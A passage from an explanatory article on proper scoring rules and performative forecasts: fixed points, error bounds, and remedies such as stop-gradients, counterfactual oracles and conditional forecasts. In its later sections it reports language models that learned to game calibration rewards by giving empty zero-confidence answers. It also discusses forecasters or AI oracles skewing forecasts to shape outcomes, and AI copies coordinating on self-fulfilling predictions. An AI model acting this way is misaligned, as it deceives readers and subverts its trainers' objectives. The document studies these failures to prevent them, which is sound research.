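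If the teacher averages ten zero-one scores, reading the essay raises the student's expected score from 0.5 to 0.55. If the teacher instead scores only the mistake on which the student's answer moved furthest from its starting probability, reading the essay raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. The gain is ten times as large, although the maximum score is the same.

The student has no reason to misreport, because the rule is equivalent to letting her choose the question on which she expects to score best and answer it honestly. If the updated beliefs are spread symmetrically around the starting ones, no proper score with the same payment limit gives a larger gain. Otherwise, a score of this kind still achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible gain. In the worst case, the disadvantage of averaging grows in proportion to the number of questions.

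A teacher who saves time by checking one mistake chosen at random faces the same problem, because the student's expected score is the same as if the teacher checked every mistake and averaged the scores. When most essays don't contain a given mistake, the better rule gives the highest score for spotting one of the few that do.

Scoring a single question works when one effort, such as reading the essay, informs all the answers. If each answer takes separate work, a student who has worked out one has no reason to work on a second. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) analyses two kinds of score for that problem. A threshold score gives a reward only if enough answers are right. If the student needs three right answers and guesses the ones she hasn't worked on, her chance of earning it is 1/8 with no work, and it doubles with each answer she works out.

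The other kind, a truncated separate score, adds up the scores for the individual questions, subtracts a fixed amount, and limits the total to between zero and the budget. These limits can make the total improper even when every individual score is proper. Someone whose total is likely to be cut off at zero has little to lose from a bold report, like a forecaster in a contest that rewards only the top score. The designer has to choose the fixed amount and the individual scores so that the total stays proper.

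### When the organiser only partly knows the signal

Chen and Yu study an organiser who knows a set of signals the forecaster might have, but not which one she has. The organiser wants to maximise the worst-case gain. Chen and Yu restrict G to between 0 and 1, which limits the expected payment but not each individual payment.

Suppose one possible forecaster starts at 0.3 and could move to 0.2 or 0.4, and another starts at 0.7 and could move to 0.6 or 0.8. A V with its point at 0.5 gives neither of them any gain. A V with its point at 0.3 gives the first a gain of about 0.24 and the second nothing. The curve that maximizes the smaller of the two gains falls in a straight line from 1 at a belief of 0 to 0 at a belief of 0.3, stays flat until 0.7, and then rises in a straight line back to 1. It gives each forecaster a gain of 0.167, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score. Chen and Yu show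 that for any finite list of signals with finitely many possible updates, some curve made of straight segments is optimal, and they show how to compute it efficiently.

If G has flat pieces, some different reports earn the same score, as with the bet. Chen and Yu also prove that the Brier score is never the only best choice, whatever the set of possible signals, and they say that their example extends to every strictly convex G. So an organiser who only wants effort in a single step has no reason to prefer a strictly proper score.

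That changes when the organiser knows only that the updates are small. The forecaster might start from any prediction, so the worst case is wherever G has the least curvature, and a curve made of straight pieces has no curvature except at its corners. On this scale the Brier score's curvature is 8 everywhere. No other smooth G has a curvature of at least 8 everywhere, because such a G would rise above 1 at one end. The logarithmic score's curvature falls to about 5.8 at one half. Chen and Yu prove that, as the updates shrink, the Brier score is the only smooth score that achieves the best worst-case gain.

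Hartline and colleagues are credited with a looser result for limited payments and larger updates. When the organiser doesn't know the signal, the Brier score is within a constant factor of the best, at most 32, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

By Chen and Yu's measure, the logarithmic score is best when the forecaster learns by repeated flips. If her belief after n flips is q, the variance of the next update is about q(1 − q)/n², which is smaller for a lopsided coin than for a fair one. On Chen and Yu's scale, the next flip is worth about 4q(1 − q)/n² under the Brier score, which is 1/n² when her belief is 0.5 but only 0.04/n² when it is 0.99. Under the logarithmic score it is worth about 0.72/n² at every belief, so after a given number of flips she has the same incentive to flip again however lopsided the coin looks. Chen and Yu prove that this makes the logarithmic score optimal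 against all smooth alternatives for yes-or-no events. Neyman and colleagues reach a different optimum for the same kind of coin because they minimise the average error over all biases, whereas Chen and Yu maximise the incentive at the belief where it is weakest.

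## Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a newspaper that announces a 90% chance of a bank run may help to cause one, because readers will hurry to withdraw their money. A rain forecast is not performative, because announcing it doesn't affect the weather.

When a forecast is performative, meaning it influences its own outcome, the forecaster's belief depends on what she reports, unlike in the cases discussed so far. After she reports a probability p for the event, she believes its probability is f(p). A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so that it matches what she believes after making it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such forecasts when they make decisions.

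### A single number and a certain response

Suppose first that the forecast is a single number x, and the forecaster knows that the outcome will then be exactly f(x). Her score is highest only when the forecast equals the outcome, and this highest score is always the same, say 0. A forecast therefore scores 0 if it is a fixed point, meaning f(x) = x, and less than 0 otherwise. So if there is at least one fixed point, her best forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

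This argument does not use the score's slope, curvature or continuity, so squared error, absolute error and the spike score all lead her to the same forecasts. If there are several fixed points, they all tie, so the score gives her no reason to prefer one.

If some correct forecasts earn more than others, a forecaster who influences the outcome may prefer to be wrong. Suppose a forecast of x makes the outcome y = 2 + x/2, so that the only fixed point is 4, and her score is y − (x − y)². For any given outcome, this score has its only maximum at x = y, but correct forecasts of larger outcomes earn more. She earns 4 by correctly forecasting 4, but 4.25 by forecasting 5, which makes the outcome 4.5.

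A fixed point can be far from what would have happened without the forecast. Suppose a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could afford up to £2 million. She asks the treasurer how much he expects, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than his number, or for nothing if he says zero. His only accurate forecast is £0. If she instead adds £1 to his number, up to her limit, his only accurate forecast is £2 million. For any given forecast, the two rules produce amounts that differ by at most £2, but their fixed points are £2 million apart, and neither depends on the original cheque.

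Both donors respond continuously, which guarantees a fixed point. The gap f(x) − x can't be negative at a forecast of £0, because no gift is below zero, and it can't be positive at £2 million, because no gift is above that. Because f is continuous, the gap must equal zero somewhere in that range. For forecasts made up of several probabilities, Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The score doesn't have to be continuous. The spike score jumps at the outcome, but the treasurer's fixed point still exists and still earns the most.

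If the donor's response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose she gives £1 more than any forecast up to £1,999,999, but nothing if the forecast is higher. Forecasts up to that limit all miss by £1, and any higher forecast misses by its full amount. The treasurer's best choice then depends on the shape of the score. Under absolute or squared error, he is indifferent between all forecasts up to £1,999,999. Under absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the gift, he should forecast £1,999,999, because that brings the largest gift and so makes the £1 miss the smallest percentage.

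There may not even be a best forecast. Suppose a third donor gives half of whatever the treasurer forecasts, but £1 million if the treasurer forecasts zero. If forecasts can include any fraction of a penny, the treasurer can improve the squared-error score of any positive forecast by naming a smaller amount, but a forecast of zero misses by £1 million. Under the spike score, every forecast earns nothing because none can be correct.

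### A noisy response

The argument also fails if the forecaster can't be sure of the outcome, even when there is a fixed point. Let f(x) now be the average outcome after forecast x. The expected score under squared error is

−(x − f(x))² − (variance of the outcome after forecast x).

If the variance is the same for every forecast, the fixed points are still best. But suppose that when the treasurer forecasts x, a donor gives 2 + x/2 on average and the variance of her gift is x, with amounts in thousands of pounds. The fixed point is 4, where his expected score is −4. His best forecast is 2, where the average gift is 3 and his expected score is −1 − 2 = −3. This is better than the fixed point because lower forecasts make the gift easier to predict. Here too, the best forecast depends on the shape of the score. Under absolute error, with bell-shaped noise, it is about 2.2.

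### Honest probabilities earn different scores

Probability forecasts always have this problem, because the outcome of a yes-or-no event is uncertain unless its probability is 0 or 1. Every proper score is built from a convex curve G, and an honest report of p earns G(p). If the score is strictly proper, the curve is never flat, so different honest reports earn different amounts.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. If it reports p, the probability of a run becomes

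f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Working out the expected Brier scores for some possible reports gives:

| Report | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

Of the honest reports, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the highest expected score, and 0.6 has the lowest. Under any strictly proper score, the newspaper's forecaster will prefer either the lowest or the highest fixed point, because the expected score from honest reporting is a convex function of the probability, and a convex function is highest at one end of any range.

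But she does best to announce that a run is certain, which is not one of the three fixed points and makes a run nearly certain. She could have honestly reported a 10% chance, and the bank would probably have survived. Under the logarithmic score she can't risk claiming certainty, but her best report is still about 97%, which makes the chance of a run about 94%.

### What the best report trades off

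For a yes-or-no event, her expected score after reporting p is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), where g is the slope of G. This is the earlier formula with f(p) in place of a fixed belief q. If everything is smooth, differentiating with respect to p gives

g(p) + G″(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, this has to be zero:

**G″(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p) = 0.**

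The first term is the usual incentive to be accurate, which is stronger where the curvature is greater. The second comes from her influence on the event. The slope g(p) is the difference that the event makes to her score, and f′(p) is how much the event's probability rises for each unit she adds to her report. If she has said that the event is likely, she wants it to happen, and she can make it more likely by raising her report. When the umbrella shop paid her to shift her report, the shift equalled the payment rate divided by the curvature. Here the score itself provides the incentive, and g(p)f′(p) takes the place of the payment rate.

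Take a forecast of whether a concert will sell out. Readers are keener to buy tickets if they think others will, so each rise of 0.1 in the forecast raises the chance of a sell-out by 0.02. Call that an influence of 0.2. If the fixed point is 0.7, then f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7) = 0.56 + 0.2p. For the Brier score, G″ = 2 and g(p) = 2p − 1, so the condition becomes

2(0.56 − 0.8p) + 0.2(2p − 1) = 0.

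The solution is p = 0.92/1.2 ≈ 0.767.

| Report | Chance of a sell-out | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.210 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | −0.207 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.218 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.240 |

So she reports about 0.767 while believing the chance is about 0.713. She gains less than 0.003 points by doing this, but her readers get a number that is too high by more than 0.05. Someone who knew f could work out the true chance from her report, but Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and the person asking for the forecast does not.

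Under the logarithmic score, her best report is about 0.752, which makes the chance about 0.710. If the fixed point were 0.3, she would understate the chance, since she would rather the concert didn't sell out. If a confident forecast put people off, making the influence −0.2, she would hedge. With a fixed point of 0.7, she would then report about 0.671, and the chance would be about 0.706.

More influence leads to larger errors up to a point. With the fixed point still at 0.7, she reports a sell-out probability of 1 once the influence reaches 0.375, where the true chance is 0.8125. She can't report anything higher, so further influence makes her report more accurate. At an influence of 0.8, she still reports 1, and the true chance is 0.94.

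The formula also shows that a change to the score can alter this forecaster's best report even when it would not affect a forecaster without influence. If the newspaper deducts 0.4 points whenever the concert sells out, whatever she reported, the score stays strictly proper. But g(p) changes from 2p − 1 to 2p − 1.4, which is zero at 0.7, and her best report becomes exactly 0.7. The newspaper has to know the fixed point already to choose that deduction.

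### Honest forecasts are almost never optimal

At a fixed point the first term of the condition is zero, so an honest report p strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if g(p) = 0 or f′(p) = 0. In the first case, the forecaster's score at p is the same whether or not the event happens. In the second, her marginal influence on the event's probability is zero at p.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. For a twice differentiable, strictly proper score, they draw the response f at random from a distribution over smooth functions, spread out enough that neither f nor its slope takes any particular value with positive probability. The chance that an honest report is optimal is then zero, except for reports that rule out some outcome. This exception matters in a few cases, such as when announcing that a bank run is certain makes it certain, so that the announcement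 is honest and earns the top score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require smoothness. For any strictly proper score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response to the forecast makes that probability the only fixed point, yet gives the forecaster a better option than predicting it.

1. Start from a world in which any probability she reports becomes the true one. Every report is honest and earns G(p). A strictly convex curve has no highest point in its interior, so some other report earns more than the chosen fixed point.
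2. Now weaken her influence very slightly, so that the true probability always ends up a little closer to the chosen fixed point than her report was. That leaves only one fixed point. The expected scores have hardly changed, so the other report still earns more.

For example, let the fixed point be 0.5 and the influence 0.9. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5, her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she reports 0.9, the chance of the event becomes 0.86 and her expected score rises to −0.122. The slope g is zero at 0.5, so the honest report satisfies the first-order condition for an optimum, but it has the lowest expected score of any report she could make.

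*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two ways a forecast can influence a yes-or-no event, using scores that treat the two answers alike. In the drift model, the probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast, as in the concert example. In the reversion model, a confident forecast pushes the probability towards one half. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win may not bother to vote. Chan proves that under either model, no strictly proper score of this kind has even a local maximum at the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

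The two models distort forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose a candidate's original chance is 0.7. Under the reversion model with the Brier score, the forecaster does best to report about 0.648, which changes the chance to about 0.683. Chan's standard is the original chance, which in this model differs a little from the fixed point, the standard used so far. Publishing a forecast of 0.7 would lower the chance to 0.668, and the fixed point is about 0.675. The forecaster's best report is below both 0.7 and 0.675.

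Chan also adds an expected fine that grows with the distance between the forecaster's report and the original probability, as an audit might. The result holds however large the fine is, because the expected fine is smooth and has its minimum at the original probability. For a small enough deviation, it is therefore negligible next to the gain from influence. But a larger fine brings her best report closer to the original probability.

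### How large the error can be

Rearranging the condition gives the size of the error at a best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/G″(p).

The error is the influence times the slope, divided by the curvature. In the concert example, this gives 0.2 × 0.533/2 ≈ 0.053, which is exactly her error. If her best report is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than the formula gives, but not larger. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same bound for any number of outcomes, with suitable measures of influence, slope and curvature.

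For the Brier score, slope divided by curvature is p − ½, so the error is never more than half the influence. The error reaches that limit when the influence is 0.2 and the fixed point is 0.875, because the forecaster then reports 1 when the true chance is 0.9. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), which never exceeds about 0.224, so the error is always less than a quarter of the influence.

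Tripling the score doesn't help, because it triples both the slope and the curvature. A larger score did make the umbrella shop's bribe less tempting, because the bribe came from outside the score.

If the influence never exceeds some L below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the error divided by 1 − L. This is because the report's distance from the fixed point is at most the error plus the distance from f(p) to the fixed point, and f(p) is at most L times as far from the fixed point as the report is. For the concert, the bound is 0.053/0.8 ≈ 0.067, which again equals the actual distance.

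As L approaches 1, this second bound becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that no better bound can replace it. In their example, the response rises at a rate of 0.97 until it reaches a fixed point at 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for all higher reports. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.8, she expects a Brier score of −0.16. If she reports 0, the chance of the event drops to 0.024 and she expects −0.024. Reporting 0 therefore scores better in expectation, and it is nearly accurate, but it is about as far as possible from the only honest forecast.

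### Exponential scores

The error depends on slope divided by curvature, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a score can keep this ratio small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the slope is Ke^(Kp) and the curvature is K²e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every report. An organiser who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can therefore make the error as small as he likes by choosing a large enough K.

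With an influence of 0.2, he needs K = 20 to keep the error to 0.01. The forecaster's best report on the concert is then 0.7125, and the true chance is 0.7025.

But this score makes the stakes very uneven. A small misreport lowers the expected score by about half the curvature times the square of its size, and the curvature is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as large at 0.75 as at 0.25. If the newspaper scales the payments so that a certain misreport costs the forecaster $100 near 0.75, the same misreport near 0.25 costs her about half a cent, so she would have almost no reason to take care over low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues expect the same problem with an AI model trained on such a score, which might be much worse at predicting some probabilities than others.

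No proper score avoids this. To keep the error below ε when the influence can be as large as L, the curvature has to be at least about L/ε times the slope. Since the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, the slope must grow at least exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every proper score. For a given influence, the penalty for a misreport at the most heavily penalized probability, relative to the least, grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between ¼ and ¾.

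### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, making the stakes uneven doesn't guarantee small errors either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any limit on the influence, there is some error that no proper score can rule out, and that when the influence is small, this error is proportional to it. Since the Brier score's error is also at most proportional to the influence, changing the score can reduce the error only by a constant factor.

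A contour map roughly shows why. A forecast of win, draw or lose is a point in a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. The forecaster gains by moving the true probabilities uphill. Suppose that shifting her report along a contour line does this. Only the curvature of G along the contour then limits how far she shifts it, so her error grows with the slope divided by that curvature. This ratio is the radius of the circle that best fits the contour at that point. To keep the error small however the probabilities respond to her report, every contour would have to bend as tightly as a small circle. But on any continuous surface over a triangle, some connected contour touches all three sides, and a line that bends that tightly everywhere can't reach them all.

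To estimate the typical size of the errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score. For each case, they drew five random probability distributions and made the true distribution an average of the five, weighted by the forecaster's reported probabilities. They drew 1,000 cases and dropped 52 in which the computation took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average error of the best report was 0.100, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. These are straight-line distances between lists of probabilities, so an error of 0.1 could mean giving one outcome 0.07 too much and another 0.07 too little. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

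The forecaster had a lot of influence in these cases. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, and few real forecasters can move the odds by half as much as they move their forecasts. The bound based on influence alone exceeded the errors by 0.40 on average. A bound that also used the distance between the report and an even spread over the five outcomes came within 0.064 of the errors on average, but nobody can calculate it until the forecaster has reported.

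### Rating an answer of one's own choosing

A forecaster can also influence an outcome by choosing which event to forecast. Suppose a student answers a quiz question and states the probability that her answer is right. Once she has chosen an answer, her stated probability doesn't affect whether it is right, so under a strictly proper score she reports it honestly. But she can choose the answer with her score in mind.

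If the teacher grades the student only by the Brier score, an answer with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. She does best by writing an answer she knows is wrong and giving it a probability of 0. Her forecast is then perfect, so she has an incentive to fail the quiz.

Now suppose the teacher adds one point for a right answer. The expected total is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so she does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to rate it honestly.

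Levinstein's $2 bet at a random price had the same payoff, the Brier score plus $1 if the event happened. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) applies the same calculation to answers, which count only if their stated probability reaches a threshold. A deliberately wrong answer given a probability of 0 almost never counts and earns nothing, while an honest attempt has a positive expected value at every threshold below p.

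The logarithmic score doesn't work in this role. One point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score gives an honest student

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, her expected score is about −0.19, but she can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and rating its chance of being right at 0. To maximize her expected score, she should do this whenever her best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

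If a right answer earns λ points, the expected total for an honest report is λp + G(p). This total never falls as p rises if and only if the slope of G is never below −λ. G is convex, so its slope is lowest at p = 0, and only that slope needs checking. For the Brier score it is −1, so λ = 1 is just enough to keep the total from falling. For the logarithmic score, the slope falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

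### Training language models this way

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved this condition and used the Brier version to train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The usual reward is one point for a correct answer, which gives a model no incentive to report low confidence when it is guessing. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, adding the Brier score lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03.

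Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and rewarded it with the Brier score alone. Like the student who fails on purpose, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic version gave mixed results. In a toy task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while under the Brier reward it was right 34.4% of the time. But on the factual questions, a model trained with the logarithmic reward kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of this behavior. Damani and colleagues think whether it occurs depends on the data and the size of the model.

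Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, later found models giving up on ordinary questions too. They compared several rewards, including one that doubles the weight on the Brier score. An honest attempt then earns 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. These are the accuracies of a small model on factual questions from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs:

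| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier score reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up where its chances were poor. The logarithmic reward, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range, reduced accuracy more. But on one set of mathematics problems both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero, and on another the doubled Brier score barely reduced it. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when a model will learn to exploit the reward by giving up.

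A further experiment compared rewards that all make honest effort optimal but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models trained on rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence tended to be more overconfident, although in theory they should have been equally honest under every reward. The shape of the reward therefore affected what the models learned even though its maximum was in the right place.

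A Brier term may be unnecessary if other rewards serve the same purpose. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines one with rewards that depend on a model's confidence across many questions, and reports that removing the Brier term made little difference or helped.

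## Ways to make honest forecasts optimal again

The concert forecaster reported 0.767 when the chance of a sell-out was about 0.713, because she took into account how her report would affect ticket sales. If she had treated that chance as fixed when choosing her report, any strictly proper score would have led her to report it honestly. Several remedies therefore hold the probabilities of the outcomes fixed while the forecaster chooses her report, so that an honest report has the best expected score, as it does when she forecasts rain.

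### Stable forecasts

A forecast is stable if no other report would have had a higher expected score, given the probabilities that this forecast produced. In symbols, p* is stable if

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every report p.

Both sides use the same probability, f(p*), so the comparison ignores what the other reports would have caused. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for machine learning in general. Treutlein and Hudson show that under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points:

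1. If f(p*) = p*, then p* is the honest report for the probability it produces. No report scores better, so p* is stable.
2. If p* is stable, it is a best report for the probability f(p*). Under strict propriety the only best report for that probability is f(p*) itself, so p* = f(p*).

In the concert example, only 0.7 is stable. A report of 0.767 isn't, because once the chance is 0.713, a report of 0.713 would have scored about 0.003 better.

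The only property of the score that the proof uses is strict propriety. But strict propriety alone doesn't give the forecaster a reason to choose a stable forecast, since she can get a higher score by forecasting 0.767. Something else has to stop her from exploiting her influence.

### Repeated retraining

One way is to replace the forecaster's judgement with a routine. The newspaper publishes a forecast p and records how often the event happens while p is in print. It then publishes the forecast that would have scored best on those outcomes, which under any strictly proper score is the observed frequency, f(p), and repeats the process.

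For the concert, f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. If the newspaper starts at 0.2, its next forecasts are 0.6, 0.68 and 0.696, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.7.

The bank had three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining moves towards 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and towards 0.9 from any above it. The fixed point at 0.6 is stable by the definition above, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. So the starting forecast determines which fixed point retraining leads to. The choice of strictly proper score has no effect, because they all produce the same sequence of forecasts. Forecasting that a run is certain earned the best Brier score, but retraining doesn't settle there, because the next forecast is 0.946.

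Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI system that worked this way could be safer, since it would be honest and wouldn't choose among the fixed points to serve any goal. It could still predict a 90% chance of a bank run and so help cause one.

Retraining also requires that a fixed point exist. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% brings extra care, which lowers the death rate to 20%. The next forecast is then 20%, which removes the extra care, and the forecasts alternate forever. A forecaster who optimised her score would report exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

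If the influence never exceeds some limit below 1, as with the concert, retraining converges to the only fixed point from any start.

### Stop-gradients

A learner can also adjust its forecast in small steps. A stop-gradient is an instruction in a training program to treat part of a calculation as a constant when working out a slope. If the program treats f(p) as a constant, the influence term from the last section drops out of the slope of the expected score, which leaves only the accuracy term:

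G″(p)(f(p) − p).

Where the curvature G″ is positive, this is zero only at a fixed point, and otherwise it points from the report towards the probability that the report produces. Small steps can also converge in some cases where full retraining does not. Suppose the fixed point is 0.5 and each rise of 0.1 in the forecast lowers the chance by 0.15. Full retraining from 0.4 gives 0.65, then 0.275, and overshoots further each time. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way to the resulting probability each round settles at 0.5.

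The shape of the score still matters for learning, because its curvature has to be positive. Under the fourth-power score, a concert forecast that starts at 0.45 and moves in small steps gets stuck at 0.5, even though a forecast of 0.5 makes the chance of a sell-out 0.66.

Ordinary training on outcomes already includes a stop-gradient. After each event, the learner moves its forecast in the direction that would have improved the score for the outcome that occurred. On average, this is the same step as above. But a learner that tries many forecasts and keeps whichever has the best average score would take its influence into account, and would learn to forecast a bank run with certainty. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training methods can have the same effect unnoticed if it keeps the methods that produce the best scores. So relying on stop-gradients instead of a carefully chosen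 score requires assuming that no part of the process that shapes the learner selects for influence.

Using many forecasters achieves nearly the same result without changing how any of them reasons. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of 50 forecasts for the concert and scores each forecaster separately. Each now has a fiftieth of the influence, 0.004 instead of 0.2. In equilibrium, under the Brier score, they all report about 0.701 and the true chance is 0.7002. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, in a simple model of a prediction market, each trader's error is at most the error bound from the last section multiplied by the trader's share of the market. A trader with a large share can still make the market's forecast wrong.

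### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle keeps the probability fixed by hiding the forecast. An oracle in this sense is an AI system that only answers questions, but a newspaper could use the method with a human forecaster:

1. The forecaster submits her forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Suppose the newspaper withholds one forecast in ten.
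3. If the draw withholds the forecast, a machine stores it, waits for the outcome and then calculates the score.
4. Otherwise the newspaper prints the forecast, and the forecaster gets a score of zero whatever happens.

If q₀ is the chance of the event when nobody reads the forecast, her expected score is 0.1 × S(p, q₀). Her report can't change q₀, so she does best to report q₀ under any strictly proper score. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, points out that this works only if, when the system withholds a forecast, the outcome has the same probability whatever the forecast was. The condition would fail if, for example, a clerk read the stored forecasts and told his friends. Armstrong also shows that the oracle doesn't need a reward. It can be a system that only predicts the next observation, as long as it always answers as though nobody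 will read its prediction.

An obvious objection is that the printed forecast describes what would happen if nobody printed it. Suppose the concert would have a 60% chance of selling out if the newspaper printed no forecast. The forecaster reports 0.6, and once readers have seen that number the chance rises to 0.68. At the hospital, suppose doctors give extra care only if they see a forecast. The forecaster reports a 90% risk of death, the doctors step in, and the risk falls to 20%. Her forecast is far from the resulting risk, but it gives the doctors the information they need. Armstrong considers such forecasts easier to interpret than self-confirming ones because they don't depend on their own effects. He also suggests comparing the two kinds of forecast to estimate how far a prediction could manipulate its readers. For the concert, the forecast that ignores its own effect is 0.6 and the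 self-confirming one is 0.7.

The objection is more serious when the forecast has a large effect, because readers then learn little from the published number about what will actually happen. It matters less when readers want a warning about what will happen if they do nothing.

Using several such oracles creates another problem. Suppose two newspapers forecast the same bank run, and whenever one withholds its forecast, the other prints its own. Each forecaster is then predicting a world that contains the other's forecast. If either prints p, the other's best report is f(p). In equilibrium they both report 0.1, both report 0.6 or both report 0.9, so the fixed points return even though neither forecaster influences their own score.

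Two copies of the same AI system might do worse. If each reasons that the other will do the same as it does, both can announce that a run is certain. Each then expects a Brier score of −0.054 on the days that count, compared with −0.09 if both say 0.9. The newspapers can prevent this by withholding all their forecasts on the same days, but they have to know about every forecaster whose reports might matter.

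### Forecasts for each possible action

Often a forecast affects the outcome only because someone acts on it. The hospital can then ask for two forecasts, one if the patient gets extra care and one if the patient doesn't. The correct answers are 20% and 90%, and neither changes when the doctors read the forecasts. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

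Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when forecasts conditional on the action taken make honesty optimal again. The forecast must affect the outcome only through that action. Suppose there will be many Covid cases without social distancing and few with it, and a government imposes distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half. No single probability can then be correct, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays correct after publication.

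The condition fails if the forecast also affects the outcome by another route. For example, if the forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government decides, conditioning on distancing doesn't separate the forecast from the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist if and only if the conditioning variables block every path from forecast to outcome. They admit that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

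Describing the actions too coarsely causes the same problem. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes, so a pessimistic forecast for one restaurant might lead him to order something cheap there. Listing every dish at every restaurant solves this but makes the list long. Hudson shows that the diner can search the list by repeated halving, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

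### Lying about the road not taken

Separation guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but Othman and Sandholm discovered in 2010 that the forecaster may still have a reason to lie. In their example, a decision maker chooses between two actions, which we can think of as a firm's advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has a 25% chance. The firm runs the campaign with the higher forecast and scores the forecaster only on that one, because it never learns how the other would have done.

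| Forecast for A / for B | Campaign the firm runs | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 / 0.25 | B | −0.19 | −0.562 |

She expects a better score if she talks the firm out of the better campaign, because her forecast for B is accurate and nobody will test her forecast for A.

If the score treats success and failure alike, an honest forecast has its lowest expected score at a probability of one half, so the forecaster prefers the campaign whose result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no such score can avoid this if the firm always follows the most favourable forecast. The same problem arises in the hospital. If the forecaster gives an honest pair of forecasts, the doctors provide extra care and she expects a Brier score of −0.16. If she claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, they withhold it and she expects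 a better score of −0.09.

With only two outcomes, the firm can fix this by adding a point for success. An honest forecast of q then scores q² on average, as it did for the student who rated her own quiz answers. The forecaster expects 0.25 from campaign A and 0.06 from campaign B, so she wants the firm to run A. But this score no longer treats success and failure alike, so the firm has to say which outcome it prefers.

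### What a single expert will reveal

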